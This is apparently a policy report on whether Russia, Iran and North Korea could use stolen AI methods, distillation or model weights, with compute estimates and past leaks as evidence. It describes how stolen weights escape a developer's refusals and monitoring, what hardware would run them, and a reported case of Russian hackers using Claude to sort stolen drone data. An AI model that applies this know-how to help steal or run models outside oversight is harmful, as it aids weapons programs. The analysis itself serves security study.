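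No public Russian record since 2022 compares with the VPK's annual accounts, which listed what designers had asked for, what arrived and how much time they thought it saved. Without such a record, the evidence will always make smuggling look more important than theft, because Ukrainian investigators can read the maker's name on a foreign chip from a wrecked missile, but no similar label identifies a stolen algorithm in its guidance software.

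The lack of public evidence therefore cannot show that Russian hackers have failed, or that Russian designers have ignored what the hackers stole. New weapons take years to develop, so a design taken in 2022 might not have reached the battlefield yet. But Russia still buys other countries' chips and tools, which shows that its arms makers still need them despite the theft.

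## Could these states use stolen AI research methods?

A stolen AI research method would probably help Russia somewhat and Iran in a few narrow tasks. It would do little for North Korea unless North Korea sold it. Engineers can try a new method in software much faster than they can test a missile or grow a batch of vaccine. But training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips called accelerators, which sanctions make hard for all three states to buy.

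### What an algorithmic insight is

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition excludes chips, raw data, the finished model and general knowledge that is already public.

Some insights apply during training. For example, developers found that training a smaller model on more text often gave better results for the same amount of computing. Others improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes it toward the kind they prefer. Still others make inference, the running of a finished model, faster or cheaper. For instance, a small model can draft the next few words for a large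 model to check.

Each of these insights takes only a sentence or two to explain, though others fill tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Specialists at their workshop said that even the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

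A thief can apply a stolen research insight to every model he trains afterwards, but unlike stolen model weights, it doesn't give him a capability he can deploy at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone who stole RLHF before its inventors published it. He would have gained no new model, but could have made each of his later ones much more useful.

This lasting advantage goes only to a recipient with "sufficient compute, data, and engineering talent" to apply the insight. In the terms used for vaccines and weapons, these are absorptive capacity and complementary assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who lacks them could still sell the insight to someone better equipped, or use it to close a specific gap instead of building a whole system.

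RAND did not measure any of this. Its study drew on 20 specialists, focused mainly on how to protect insights, and did not estimate what stealing a particular insight would be worth. The contrast between weights and insights is also not a strict one, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it.

### Easy to try, hard to finish

R-Pharm lost about a month and a half when a batch of Sputnik V failed. By contrast, a programmer can test a new AI technique by adding it to a small model, training the model for a few days and comparing it with the old version. If the technique doesn't work, the programmer can reuse the chips for the next attempt.

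AI engineers can also study working examples without the visits and phone calls that builders of the TEA laser relied on. They can download an open-weight model, along with the code that runs it, and examine how it works. They usually won't find the training data or a record of what the developers tried first.

Large training runs are much harder to get right. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and a run may become unstable after weeks of apparently normal progress. Engineers then have to work out whether the data, the code or a faulty chip caused the problem. They also need judgment to choose and clean the training text, and practice in keeping thousands of chips working together, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

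The GigaChat models from Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, show how much work can remain after a developer knows the method. Sberbank's preview of its third generation had about 702 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and used several design features that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already published. Yet Sberbank reports in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* that the preview averaged 43.6 in head-to-head comparisons of answers, while its older model averaged 59.1.

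The finished version was the same size and averaged 81.6. Between the two versions, Sberbank's engineers had improved the data and added a full stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Researchers had published that technique in 2023, but the engineers had to redesign it for their type of model. They also had to make the model less likely to get stuck in loops.

These are Sberbank's own scores, and people expect a preview to be rough. Still, the engineers needed a lot of practical work to get results from published methods. But they succeeded, which suggests that a country with a strong software industry can learn these skills under sanctions.

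### What a threefold saving is worth

Suppose a company trains a leading model in three months. A state with one hundredth of the company's computing power would need 25 years to train the same model. If the state stole a method that cut the computing required by a factor of three, training would still take more than eight years, and the model would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

| State's computing power, relative to the company's | Training time without the method | Training time with it |
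|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 months | 2 months |
| One tenth | 2 years and 6 months | 10 months |
| One hundredth | 25 years | 8 years and 4 months |

If a state is short of computing power by a factor of k, a stolen method that cuts the computing needed by a factor of s reduces the shortage to k/s. Suppose each method cuts it by a factor of three. A state with half the company's computing power could then close the gap with one method, but a state with a hundredth would need five, since four give a factor of only 81. This assumes that the savings multiply, and they often don't, because two methods may remove the same waste. The state with a hundredth would do better to train a smaller model, which a stolen method would improve but not enough to rival the company's.

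Another way to value the method is by the time it saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a method that gives a threefold gain is worth about a year of the whole field's progress. If the owner publishes it or someone else discovers it six months after the theft, the thief has saved at most six months, and some insights keep their value for only weeks.

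Leading AI developers have been increasing the computing they use for training about fivefold a year, and better methods add a threefold gain each year. Together, these make their effective computing grow about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, they would offset a one-time threefold gain from stolen methods in about five months.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, despite being trained with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts cited in the RAND study put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek overcame a tenfold disadvantage with a strong team and a large stock of chips, so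 its success is weak evidence that a state with neither could do the same.

The hundredfold example leaves out one way theft could help a poorly equipped state. Developers run many experiments before the final run to find out which ideas work, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excluded them. A thief who gets the results doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments. This could help a state that is short of chips more than any saving in the final run, provided its engineers trust the results enough to skip checking them.

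### Russia's models and chips

Of the three countries, Russia could make the most use of a stolen method, because it already trains large models. *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sberbank released its newest model, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, in July 2026. The model has 432 billion parameters and uses 28 billion at a time. Sberbank's engineers designed their own way of combining two methods for handling long texts, and for each feature meant to speed up the model, they included another to keep training stable. A team that can do this could probably understand most of what it stole.

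The earlier 702-billion-parameter model is probably the largest Russian training run whose size outsiders can estimate. It used 36 billion parameters at a time, and SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* gives its training text as 14 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ calculations

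The estimate assumes that the model was trained on the text once. DeepSeek's published 2024 figures for V3 give a similar result. Russia has therefore managed a training run about as large as the one that made DeepSeek famous, but a country would need to increase its computing fivefold every year to keep pace with the leaders.

In Sberbank's tests, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 against 61.0 for DeepSeek's V3.2, a model from December 2025. It did much worse on a test of command-line work, scoring 13.5 to V3.2's 29.2. The overall result roughly fits the view of Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, who said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, whose developers had no shortage of computing power (Kommersant, 2026).

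Gref told the same conference that the winner is whoever can run many experiments in parallel, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026). If he is right, stolen experimental results would help where Russia is weakest. But Gref has an interest in blaming the chips rather than his own staff. Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, disagreed with the emphasis on size and said that how people use a model matters more.

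Russia's chip supply is poor, but Sberbank, the bank that develops the GigaChat language models, evidently had access to restricted chips. The GigaChat team's entry on MERA, a Russian site that ranks language models, lists 32 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which the United States has barred from sale to Russia since 2022. Sberbank may have used them outside Russia, and the number it used for testing doesn't show how many it has for training.

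Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in May 2026 that the bank was not yet using Chinese chips, according to RB.RU (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes the bank's equipment as a mix of Chinese chips, Russian chips and stockpiled Western ones, but Gref is the better source. He hopes to buy Chinese chips, but ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are competing for Huawei's, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026). Another Russian bank, VTB, has been testing Chinese accelerators at a center in China because testing and delivery are difficult in Russia. Russia's own chipmakers hope to reach a standard by 2030 that the leading manufacturers had reached about 25 years earlier.

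TechCentral.ie reports that active construction of Russian data centers also fell by more than 41 percent between May 2023 and May 2026. The figure covers all data centers, so it is only a rough indicator for AI.

Other Russian companies rely on foreign models. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, built its Alice AI language model by further training open-source weights, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*. This is hard to reconcile with a claim on the website of Russia's AI Alliance, which includes Yandex, that its members built their models as a "sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers." Yandex's customers also use foreign models directly. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models handled only 54 percent of the text on its business platform, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Chinese models handled about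 35 percent and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5 percent.

This reliance limits what theft can add. A Russian company that can download a good Chinese model and read how its developers made it needs a stolen method only if that method is better than the published ones. Russian developers also work on efficiency themselves. In bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders*, Stanislav Yezhov of the Russian software company Astra Group suggests that having to work with little computing power could become a strength.

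Russia has also lost many of the people who could apply a stolen method. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, cites the "emigration of huge numbers of specialists" and the companies Russians have founded abroad. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up Nebius, a Dutch company that has agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev blames Russia's stagnation on weak property rights and concentrated political power, and dismisses GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state. That is a fair judgment of its commercial success, but a government that steals research for its own use may not care whether the product sells abroad.

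### Iran and North Korea

Iran's position is much weaker. The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025) reports that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for accelerators on gray markets and cannot use the big American cloud services. Power cuts would interrupt any large data center. Iranian officials once spoke of investing $20 billion in AI but have earmarked only $115 million. At triple the world price, that would buy about $38 million worth of hardware, less than a tenth of what analysts think DeepSeek spent. This comparison is rough because the armed forces may have their own money.

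Iranian officials describe the country's computing capacity more favorably. In *Iran making heavy investment in buying GPUs*, Vice President Hossein Afshin claims that the country has "a very good calculation infrastructure." In March 2025 he unveiled a national AI platform that officials said would keep working under sanctions, partly because it used open-source technology, according to Iran International. CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, an official account, reports that he credited the platform to a "robust" collection of GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator. But in Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, he was still promising to bring all the GPUs online and warning of a slight delay.

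Iran has AI researchers, and The National cites a ranking that places the country 15th in the world for AI publications. But its engineers have trouble turning papers into products, and reports suggest that more young specialists are leaving. Kiselev writes that members of Iran's elite seized successful technology companies and that many entrepreneurs then gave up. Iranian scientists could probably understand a stolen insight and might even improve on it, but few organizations in the country could use it to train a large model.

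Stolen methods are more likely to help with smaller jobs. Alireza Karami, a specialist in industrial AI, told The National that Iranian models were "impressive but small in scale." One of them, Rakhsh AI, is a Persian-language chatbot that runs on Iran's domestic internet. A stolen post-training method could improve a model like this at low cost, or improve a foreign open-weight model that Iranian engineers had downloaded and adapted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods used after the main training, or while a model is running, as ones that small teams can use without the resources for a full training run.

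Iran might also use stolen methods in its drones. Sources linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards claim that two types of Iranian drone carry missiles with AI targeting, though they have released no details. The software in a weapon has to run on a small chip, so a method for shrinking a model could help even without a data center. Iran's long experience in building drones would help it tell whether the method worked. Lacking such a method would be the kind of narrow gap that the RAND study described.

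North Korea is harder to judge because there is no reliable public count of its accelerators. It may have the money for them. MSMT estimates that the cryptocurrency North Korean hackers stole in the first nine months of 2025 was worth more than ten times Iran's earmarked AI budget. But a training center needs thousands of compatible chips in one place, with steady electricity and experienced staff. Supplying one is much harder than supplying a missile factory, which North Korea's smugglers can do a few parts at a time.

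Selling a stolen insight might suit North Korea better than using it, since its hackers already steal for profit. But a short idea is hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge it without hearing it and has little reason to pay once he has. Detailed code or experimental records would be easier to sell, because the seller can show a sample and hold back the rest. Russia would be an obvious customer, as it already trades weapons with North Korea and has engineers who could use the material. The sale would save Russia's program time, while North Korea would get only money or whatever else Russia gave in return.

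### Distillation

Developers can also learn from a rival's model without stealing its methods or weights. In distillation, they collect answers from the rival's model and train their own to produce similar ones. They may be ordinary customers or pose as such. Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count it among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success.

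Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model, falls between stealing a method and stealing a model. The answers contain the results of the rival's training, so the copier can skip much of the research. But the copier still needs accelerators, engineers and a model to train, and learns little about how the rival made its model.

The amount of computing a developer needs depends on whether he starts from an existing model. Training a downloaded model with 32 billion parameters on a billion tokens of a rival's answers takes about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations for one pass, by the rule of thumb used for GigaChat. That is roughly one sixteen-thousandth of the GigaChat run. A small team could manage it, although it would also have to pay for the answers and for failed attempts. Building a large model from scratch would still require computing on the scale of a full training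 run, even if the training text included a rival's answers.

Russia could do either. Sberbank says its training text included about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text written by AI models. It does not name the models, so the text may have come from its own rather than a rival's, but the figure shows that its engineers already know how to prepare such text and train on it at very large scale. Iran could probably manage the less demanding version, with a downloaded model and a narrow subject.

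The copier also has to know what to ask. A model trained on a rival's answers about chemistry won't learn much about radar, and somebody has to notice when the answers are wrong. Spies who don't know which files matter have a similar problem, but the copier can keep asking until the owner notices and closes the account. A small model may also imitate the style of a better one without acquiring its ability to solve new problems. Someone who steals the weights avoids these difficulties, because they get the entire model and can use it without further training.

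## Do stolen model weights run without the expertise that made them?

For the most part, stolen model weights run without the expertise that made them. Engineers who could never have trained a leading AI model can run one, as many do with the models that companies give away. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 accelerators, and Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four. A thief could run a stolen model like this on a tiny share of the hardware its developers needed. The thief's gain would depend on how many copies they could run and how much better the model was than free ones.

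### A finished product in a file

Model weights are the working part of a machine, whereas a blueprint describes a machine that somebody still has to build. The weights are numbers that computers adjust over and over during training until the model's answers are good. The developers' knowledge of how to choose data and keep a long training run stable affects those numbers. Anyone who later puts a question through the same calculations gets answers of the same quality, even without knowing why the numbers have the values they do.

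A RAND study (2024) of how to protect weights from theft describes them as the culmination of everything training requires, including computing power, data and better methods. Reproducing the weights takes all of that, but running them takes only computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, or internal structure. The study cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

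The American drone that Iran captured was also a finished product, but Iran apparently could not make an exact copy. To use Elleman's cake comparison, someone who steals weights also gets a cake without the recipe, but he can make as many exact copies of the cake as he likes. The PRODAS software for designing artillery shells is a closer parallel, because its users in Iran did not need to know how to write it.

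Not having the training recipe becomes a problem when the thief wants a better model, because he would have to develop it with his own skills and accelerators.

### What else a model needs to run

The thief needs a description of the architecture, such as how many layers of calculation the model has and how they connect. He also needs the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces the model works on, and inference software, which loads the weights, runs the calculations and turns the results back into text.

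With an open-weight model, the developer supplies most of this. Red Hat, an American software company, has a guide to running Mistral's previous large model on eight accelerators. The guide's command tells the software to use Mistral's own settings file and weight format. Even so, Mistral admitted in its notes on the model that it had not had time to make it work with Transformers, a widely used software library, and recommended vLLM, another free program, instead.

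Nobody would have written a guide for a stolen private model. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, says in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a thief can't always work out the full architecture from the weights and would also need some understanding of machine learning. But Nevo calls these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. Banerjee adds in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that someone able to steal a model's weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too.

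Engineers running a stolen model can find many of their mistakes quickly. A wrong tokenizer or a misplaced layer usually produces gibberish at once, and they can change the setting and try again within minutes. The physicists who copied the TEA laser lacked this kind of feedback, because a laser that didn't fire gave little sign of which part was wrong. Smaller mistakes in running a model are harder to notice. A model with one slightly wrong setting may write fluently but reason worse than it should, and a thief without the owner's test results to compare against might never find out.

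Making a model run fast takes more skill than making it run at all. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, estimates that engineers spent thousands of hours tuning the software for DeepSeek's V4 model after its release. They added most of the improvements to free software, so a thief could benefit from them if the stolen model resembled a published one. If its architecture was unusual, the thief's own engineers would have to do the tuning in secret.

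Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, accelerators of its own design, instead of Nvidia's chips. It mostly rents TPUs out rather than selling them, so a smuggler would find them much harder to get than Nvidia's chips. But the weights are numbers, and other chips can do the same arithmetic. Google trained its open-weight Gemma models on TPUs, and people run those models on Nvidia cards and laptops.

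Google helped provide software for running Gemma on chips other than its own TPUs, but a thief with a Gemini model might find that any code he had taken with it worked only on TPUs. His engineers would then have to rewrite the code and perhaps convert the weights to a different number format, which could make the model somewhat less accurate. This would delay a good team but probably not stop it.

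Electricity is a minor obstacle for a single copy. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which a small generator can supply.

### Does the model fit in memory?

To run a model at a reasonable speed, accelerators have to hold its weights in their own fast memory. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 1,050 gigabytes. Eight H200 accelerators with 141 gigabytes each hold 1,128 gigabytes, so the model fits with 78 gigabytes to spare.

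The model needs the spare memory to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model of about the same size, stores these results in roughly a tenth of the usual space, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing center. That comes to about 70 kilobytes per token. If Large 4 needs a similar amount, 78 gigabytes holds about 1.1 million tokens at best. Large 4 can take in a million tokens at once, so one user with a very long document could fill nearly all of that memory.

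Eight accelerators are therefore a tight fit. vLLM's guide *Kimi K2 Instruct* lists 16 H200s as the tested setup for an earlier Kimi model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

Engineers can make a model smaller by rounding its parameters. Storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, should shrink Large 4 to 525 gigabytes. The actual file is about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. It is probably larger because some parameters are kept at higher precision. The table shows how the choice of precision affects the eight H200s.

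| Storage per parameter | Size of Mistral Large 4 | Memory left on eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes (16 bits) | 2,100 GB | None, because the weights alone need 15 |
| One byte (8 bits) | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |
| Half a byte (4 bits) | About 610 GB | About 518 GB |

With four-bit storage, the same machine has more than six times as much working memory and can serve more users. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* says a four-bit Kimi model can handle texts of 256,000 tokens on eight H200s. The newer B200 accelerator holds about 180 gigabytes, so four B200s can hold Large 4 with about 110 gigabytes left over.

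Rounding reduces quality somewhat. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* reports that the four-bit version of Mistral's previous large model did worse on texts of more than 64,000 tokens and slightly worse with images. Older Nvidia chips have no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, but the software can work around this and still save memory, which would help a country that depends on old or smuggled chips. The 32 H100s that Sberbank has listed on a Russian ranking site have 80 gigabytes each, together enough for two copies of the compressed Large 4 with plenty of working memory.

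Lautier also describes versions that other developers have compressed to between 233 and 378 gigabytes. They would fit on an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, but nobody has published measurements of the loss in quality.

The largest models need more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each, more than eight H200s can hold. NVIDIA describes setups for it with 16 to 48 accelerators. American companies rarely say how big their best models are, but a model with 10 trillion parameters would need at least 36 H200s at four bits, still far fewer than the thousands needed to train it.

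### One copy or a public service

A small secret operation running one copy of a stolen model would pay more per answer than a large company does. Large 4 uses only about 50 billion of its parameters for each token, and different ones for different tokens. One user's request therefore leaves most of the model idle, though the accelerators must still hold all of it. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that models of this type need many simultaneous requests before each answer becomes cheap.

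DeepSeek used nearly as many accelerators to serve the public as it had used to train its V3 model. On one day in February 2025, it used an average of about 227 machines with eight accelerators each, or 1,814 accelerators, to process 608 billion input tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens, according to company figures reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. It had trained V3 on 2,048 accelerators of the same type, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by its engineers.

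Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it, so running it uses as much computing as training did only after it has processed three times as much text as it was trained on. A small group of users would need years to process that much text, but at DeepSeek's rate it would take about two months.

A weapons program falls between these cases. Suppose 1,000 engineers each gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) ten tasks a day, and each task used 5 million tokens. Mistral says its coding agents use millions of tokens per task, so 5 million is plausible. The engineers would use 50 billion tokens a day, about a fifteenth of what DeepSeek's service handled. At DeepSeek's efficiency, that would take about 120 accelerators. A bigger model or a less efficient operation would need more, so a few hundred is a safer guess.

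A state that could smuggle in a few hundred accelerators, but not tens of thousands, could therefore make serious use of a stolen model that it could never have trained itself. In all the earlier cases, the gap between what it took to develop a weapon and what it took to use a stolen copy was smaller.

The skills for running a large service are also becoming easier to find. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives the methods that the developers of SGLang, a free inference program, used to match the performance of DeepSeek's own system on 96 accelerators. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives a similar account of running Kimi K2 on 128 accelerators. It describes the main difficulties, such as slow communication between machines and work divided unevenly among them, which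 engineers with experience of large computer systems can learn to deal with.

### Files that have already escaped

Outsiders have run leaked models very soon after getting them. The table also includes EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool, because hackers from two of the three states are thought to have used it.

| What leaked | When | How soon outsiders used it | How it differed from today's leading models |
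|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | April 2017 | 4 weeks | A small program for breaking into Windows computers |
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | Days | An adapted version of a free model, small enough for a gaming computer |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | About a week on a laptop | At most 65 billion parameters, with a published architecture |
| Mistral's "Miqu" | January 2024 | The same day | About 70 billion parameters, already compressed for free software |

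NovelAI, an American company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, said that someone had broken into its systems. Its image model was adapted from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, so existing software needed few changes to run the stolen copy. At first the pictures did not quite match NovelAI's own. Users compared their results on a standard test picture until they found the right settings. They knew what the picture should look like because NovelAI was selling access to the same model.

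Meta gave LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for it, and one recipient evidently posted a copy online. Nevo said that Meta was giving it "to pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release it openly anyway. Meta had published the architecture and the code for running the model. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

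An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked Miqu by uploading it anonymously. According to Nevo, the model was similar to one that Mistral sold access to, and better than the ones it gave away. The file was already in a format that free software could read, so people only had to download it.

In all three cases, the architecture was public or close to a public one, and thousands of hobbyists shared their solutions openly. Engineers working for an intelligence service would have less help and might face a less familiar architecture. The leaks are good evidence that people can run a model without its developers' expertise, but their speed is probably a best case.

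EternalBlue, which the NSA wrote to exploit a flaw in Windows, is the closest precedent for Russia and North Korea. An unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published it on April 14, 2017. Four weeks later the WannaCry attack used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in Britain's National Health Service. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On June 27 the NotPetya attack, which they blamed on the Russian military, used EternalBlue to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

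Neither group of attackers needed the expertise it took to find the flaw, but both needed skilled programmers of their own because EternalBlue was only one part of each attack. The tool worked well for people who could not have made it, but it did not make up for their other mistakes. WannaCry was badly made, with an off switch that a British researcher triggered by accident on the first day, and it earned little ransom money for the damage it did.

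Microsoft had fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. The attacks succeeded because many people had not installed the fix, and EternalBlue became less useful as more of them did. But the owner of a stolen AI model can't fix or switch off a copy running on someone else's machines.

No state stole closely guarded weights in any of these cases. In August 2024, Nevo named only two leaks of leading language models, LLaMA and Miqu, and neither owner had guarded its model closely. A successful theft might not become public, though. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hacked company may never tell anyone. The thief would also have good reason to keep quiet, because the owner would probably tighten its security if it found out.

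### How much is the file worth?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that an adversary could match trillions of dollars of investment and decades of work by stealing one file of model weights. He compares such a theft to Nazi Germany getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

Aschenbrenner is writing about future models, and he concedes that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not do much for China. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, which China could use to catch up and build better models. But research requires experiments, and those need accelerators. A state with a few hundred accelerators could get ideas and code from such a model faster than it could test them. The scenario therefore fits China much better than Russia, Iran or North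 Korea, though Aschenbrenner warns that their hackers are also capable.

His comparison with bombs is also imperfect. A stolen bomb needs no further equipment to do its full damage, but it can be used only once. A stolen model can run indefinitely, and how much it does depends on how many accelerators the thief has.

Banerjee, in a short post that he describes as hastily written, gives several reasons to doubt that stolen weights are worth much. A state like Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen model, because OpenAI has more accelerators and runs them more cheaply. DeepSeek's figures and Aleph Alpha's explanation support this. The weights would also reveal little about how to do AI research, beyond the architecture. Another country might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee suspects the true value is lower if free models are only a couple of months behind.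 He thinks an unreleased model would be worth more, particularly if it greatly sped up AI research.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, considers similar doubts but concludes that weights are worth protecting. He argues that attackers still have reason to steal models despite DeepSeek's low reported training costs, because DeepSeek really spent much more and OpenAI's best models were still better. He expects that distillation, too, will sometimes fail to give attackers what they want. He also notes that most AI hardware runs models instead of training them, so it matters who has the best weights.

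Banerjee and Brundage disagree less than it seems. Brundage says that some models aren't worth guarding and that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. His argument is mainly about the best and most sensitive models, which are the ones Banerjee thinks are worth stealing.

### Comparing theft with the alternatives

A stolen model benefits a thief only to the extent that it is better than what he could have used without it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a state that steals a leading model on the day of its release gets roughly a four-month head start over one that waits for a free equivalent.

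The head start depends on when hackers steal the model, when a free equivalent appears, and how much longer the stolen model takes to set up. Suppose the free equivalent appears four months after the model's release, and the stolen model takes two months longer to set up because nobody has published software for it. Hackers would gain five months if they stole the model three months before its release, but nothing if they stole it two months after.

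A four-month gap can still matter. In a blind comparison Mistral ran on coding problems, graders preferred the answers of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 to those of Mistral Large 4 on 78 percent of the prompts. A state that needed the best available coding model might decide that the difference justified stealing it. For many other jobs, a free model would be good enough, and Russian companies already use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale.

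A state can also use a closed model through an ordinary account, even if the developer doesn't offer its service there. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed accounts used by hacking groups linked to Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. An account gives a state access to the newest version without needing its own accelerators. But the developer can read the questions and close the account, so it is poorly suited to secret weapons work.

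The owner can also make the model refuse requests. In independent cybersecurity tests that Tom's Hardware reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined some tasks and scored zero on a test of finding and repairing software flaws, but on another test it had the highest score of any model listed. RAND warns that someone who holds the weights can use a model without restrictions or monitoring, so a thief might get abilities that ordinary users can't get. But theft would not always be necessary, since Xiaomi's free MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79 percent on the test where Astra scored zero.

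### A model the thief cannot renew

Stolen weights keep working but fall behind as developers improve their models. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 through its own service in early October 2026, then kept training it for three more weeks. Its score on a test of computer work rose from 28 to 41 percent, and Mistral gave the improved version away. Anyone who had stolen the preview's weights would have had a worse model than the free one by the end of the month.

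The thief could train the stolen model further, as Yandex has done with open-weight models, to add recent information or specialist knowledge at low cost. But to keep up with the owner, he would need to steal again or have much of the expertise and hardware that the theft let him avoid.

Nevo thinks the aging of stolen weights matters most if a state aims to compete economically with the countries that have the best models. Even then, he says, a theft might put the state years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That estimate seems too high if comparable free models appear within months, but it could be right if developers stopped publishing their best work.

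Aging matters less if the thief wants the model for one harmful task. A model that can do the task today will still be able to do it after a better model comes out, just as the Soviet copy of the American bomb was useful despite its age. The stolen copy would keep its value until someone published a free model that could do the same task, which could take years if developers judged that ability too dangerous to release.

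## Can a stolen model supply the expertise a program lacks?

A stolen model might help a program understand everything else it steals. Engineers could use it to translate, sort and explain foreign documents, and to get advice as they worked. If it helped enough, a state could steal absorptive capacity along with the research. The evidence so far suggests that a capable model can supply much of the missing expertise when the product is software or text. Models from mid-2025 gave beginners much less help in the laboratory. A model can't replace a missing factory, though it may help a program find someone willing to sell the machines.

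### Reading and explaining stolen documents

Cohen and Levinthal's gatekeeper understands outside work and explains it to colleagues. A small program may have nobody who reads Dutch or Korean and also knows centrifuges or submarines. With a model, an engineer can translate documents into his own language, ask what an unexplained number refers to, and search a large set of stolen files for the few pages about the fault he is trying to fix. Lindsay thought information overload was an underrated obstacle to using stolen research, and a model would probably reduce it more than any other obstacle.

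Using a model to read stolen research would cost very little. Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 pages on the atomic bomb. At 500 words a page, that is 5 million words, or about 6.7 million tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper limit RAND gave in 2024, running a model over the whole collection would cost about $33. But the Soviet scientists under Kurchatov also repeated the American calculations and measurements. A model could have helped with the calculations, but the measurements required uranium, instruments and people who could use them.

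A model might also make it easier to use stolen files while keeping them secret. An intelligence service could let engineers question a model that had access to the files instead of showing them the files, though the answers might still give away the source. Kurchatov did something similar when he passed on what he had read as his own suggestions.

Russian hackers already use AI to sort what they steal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that it links to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, which Britain accused of attacking vaccine developers. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude models to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. After several days of reverse engineering, they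 had worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, as well as details of another, unannounced product.

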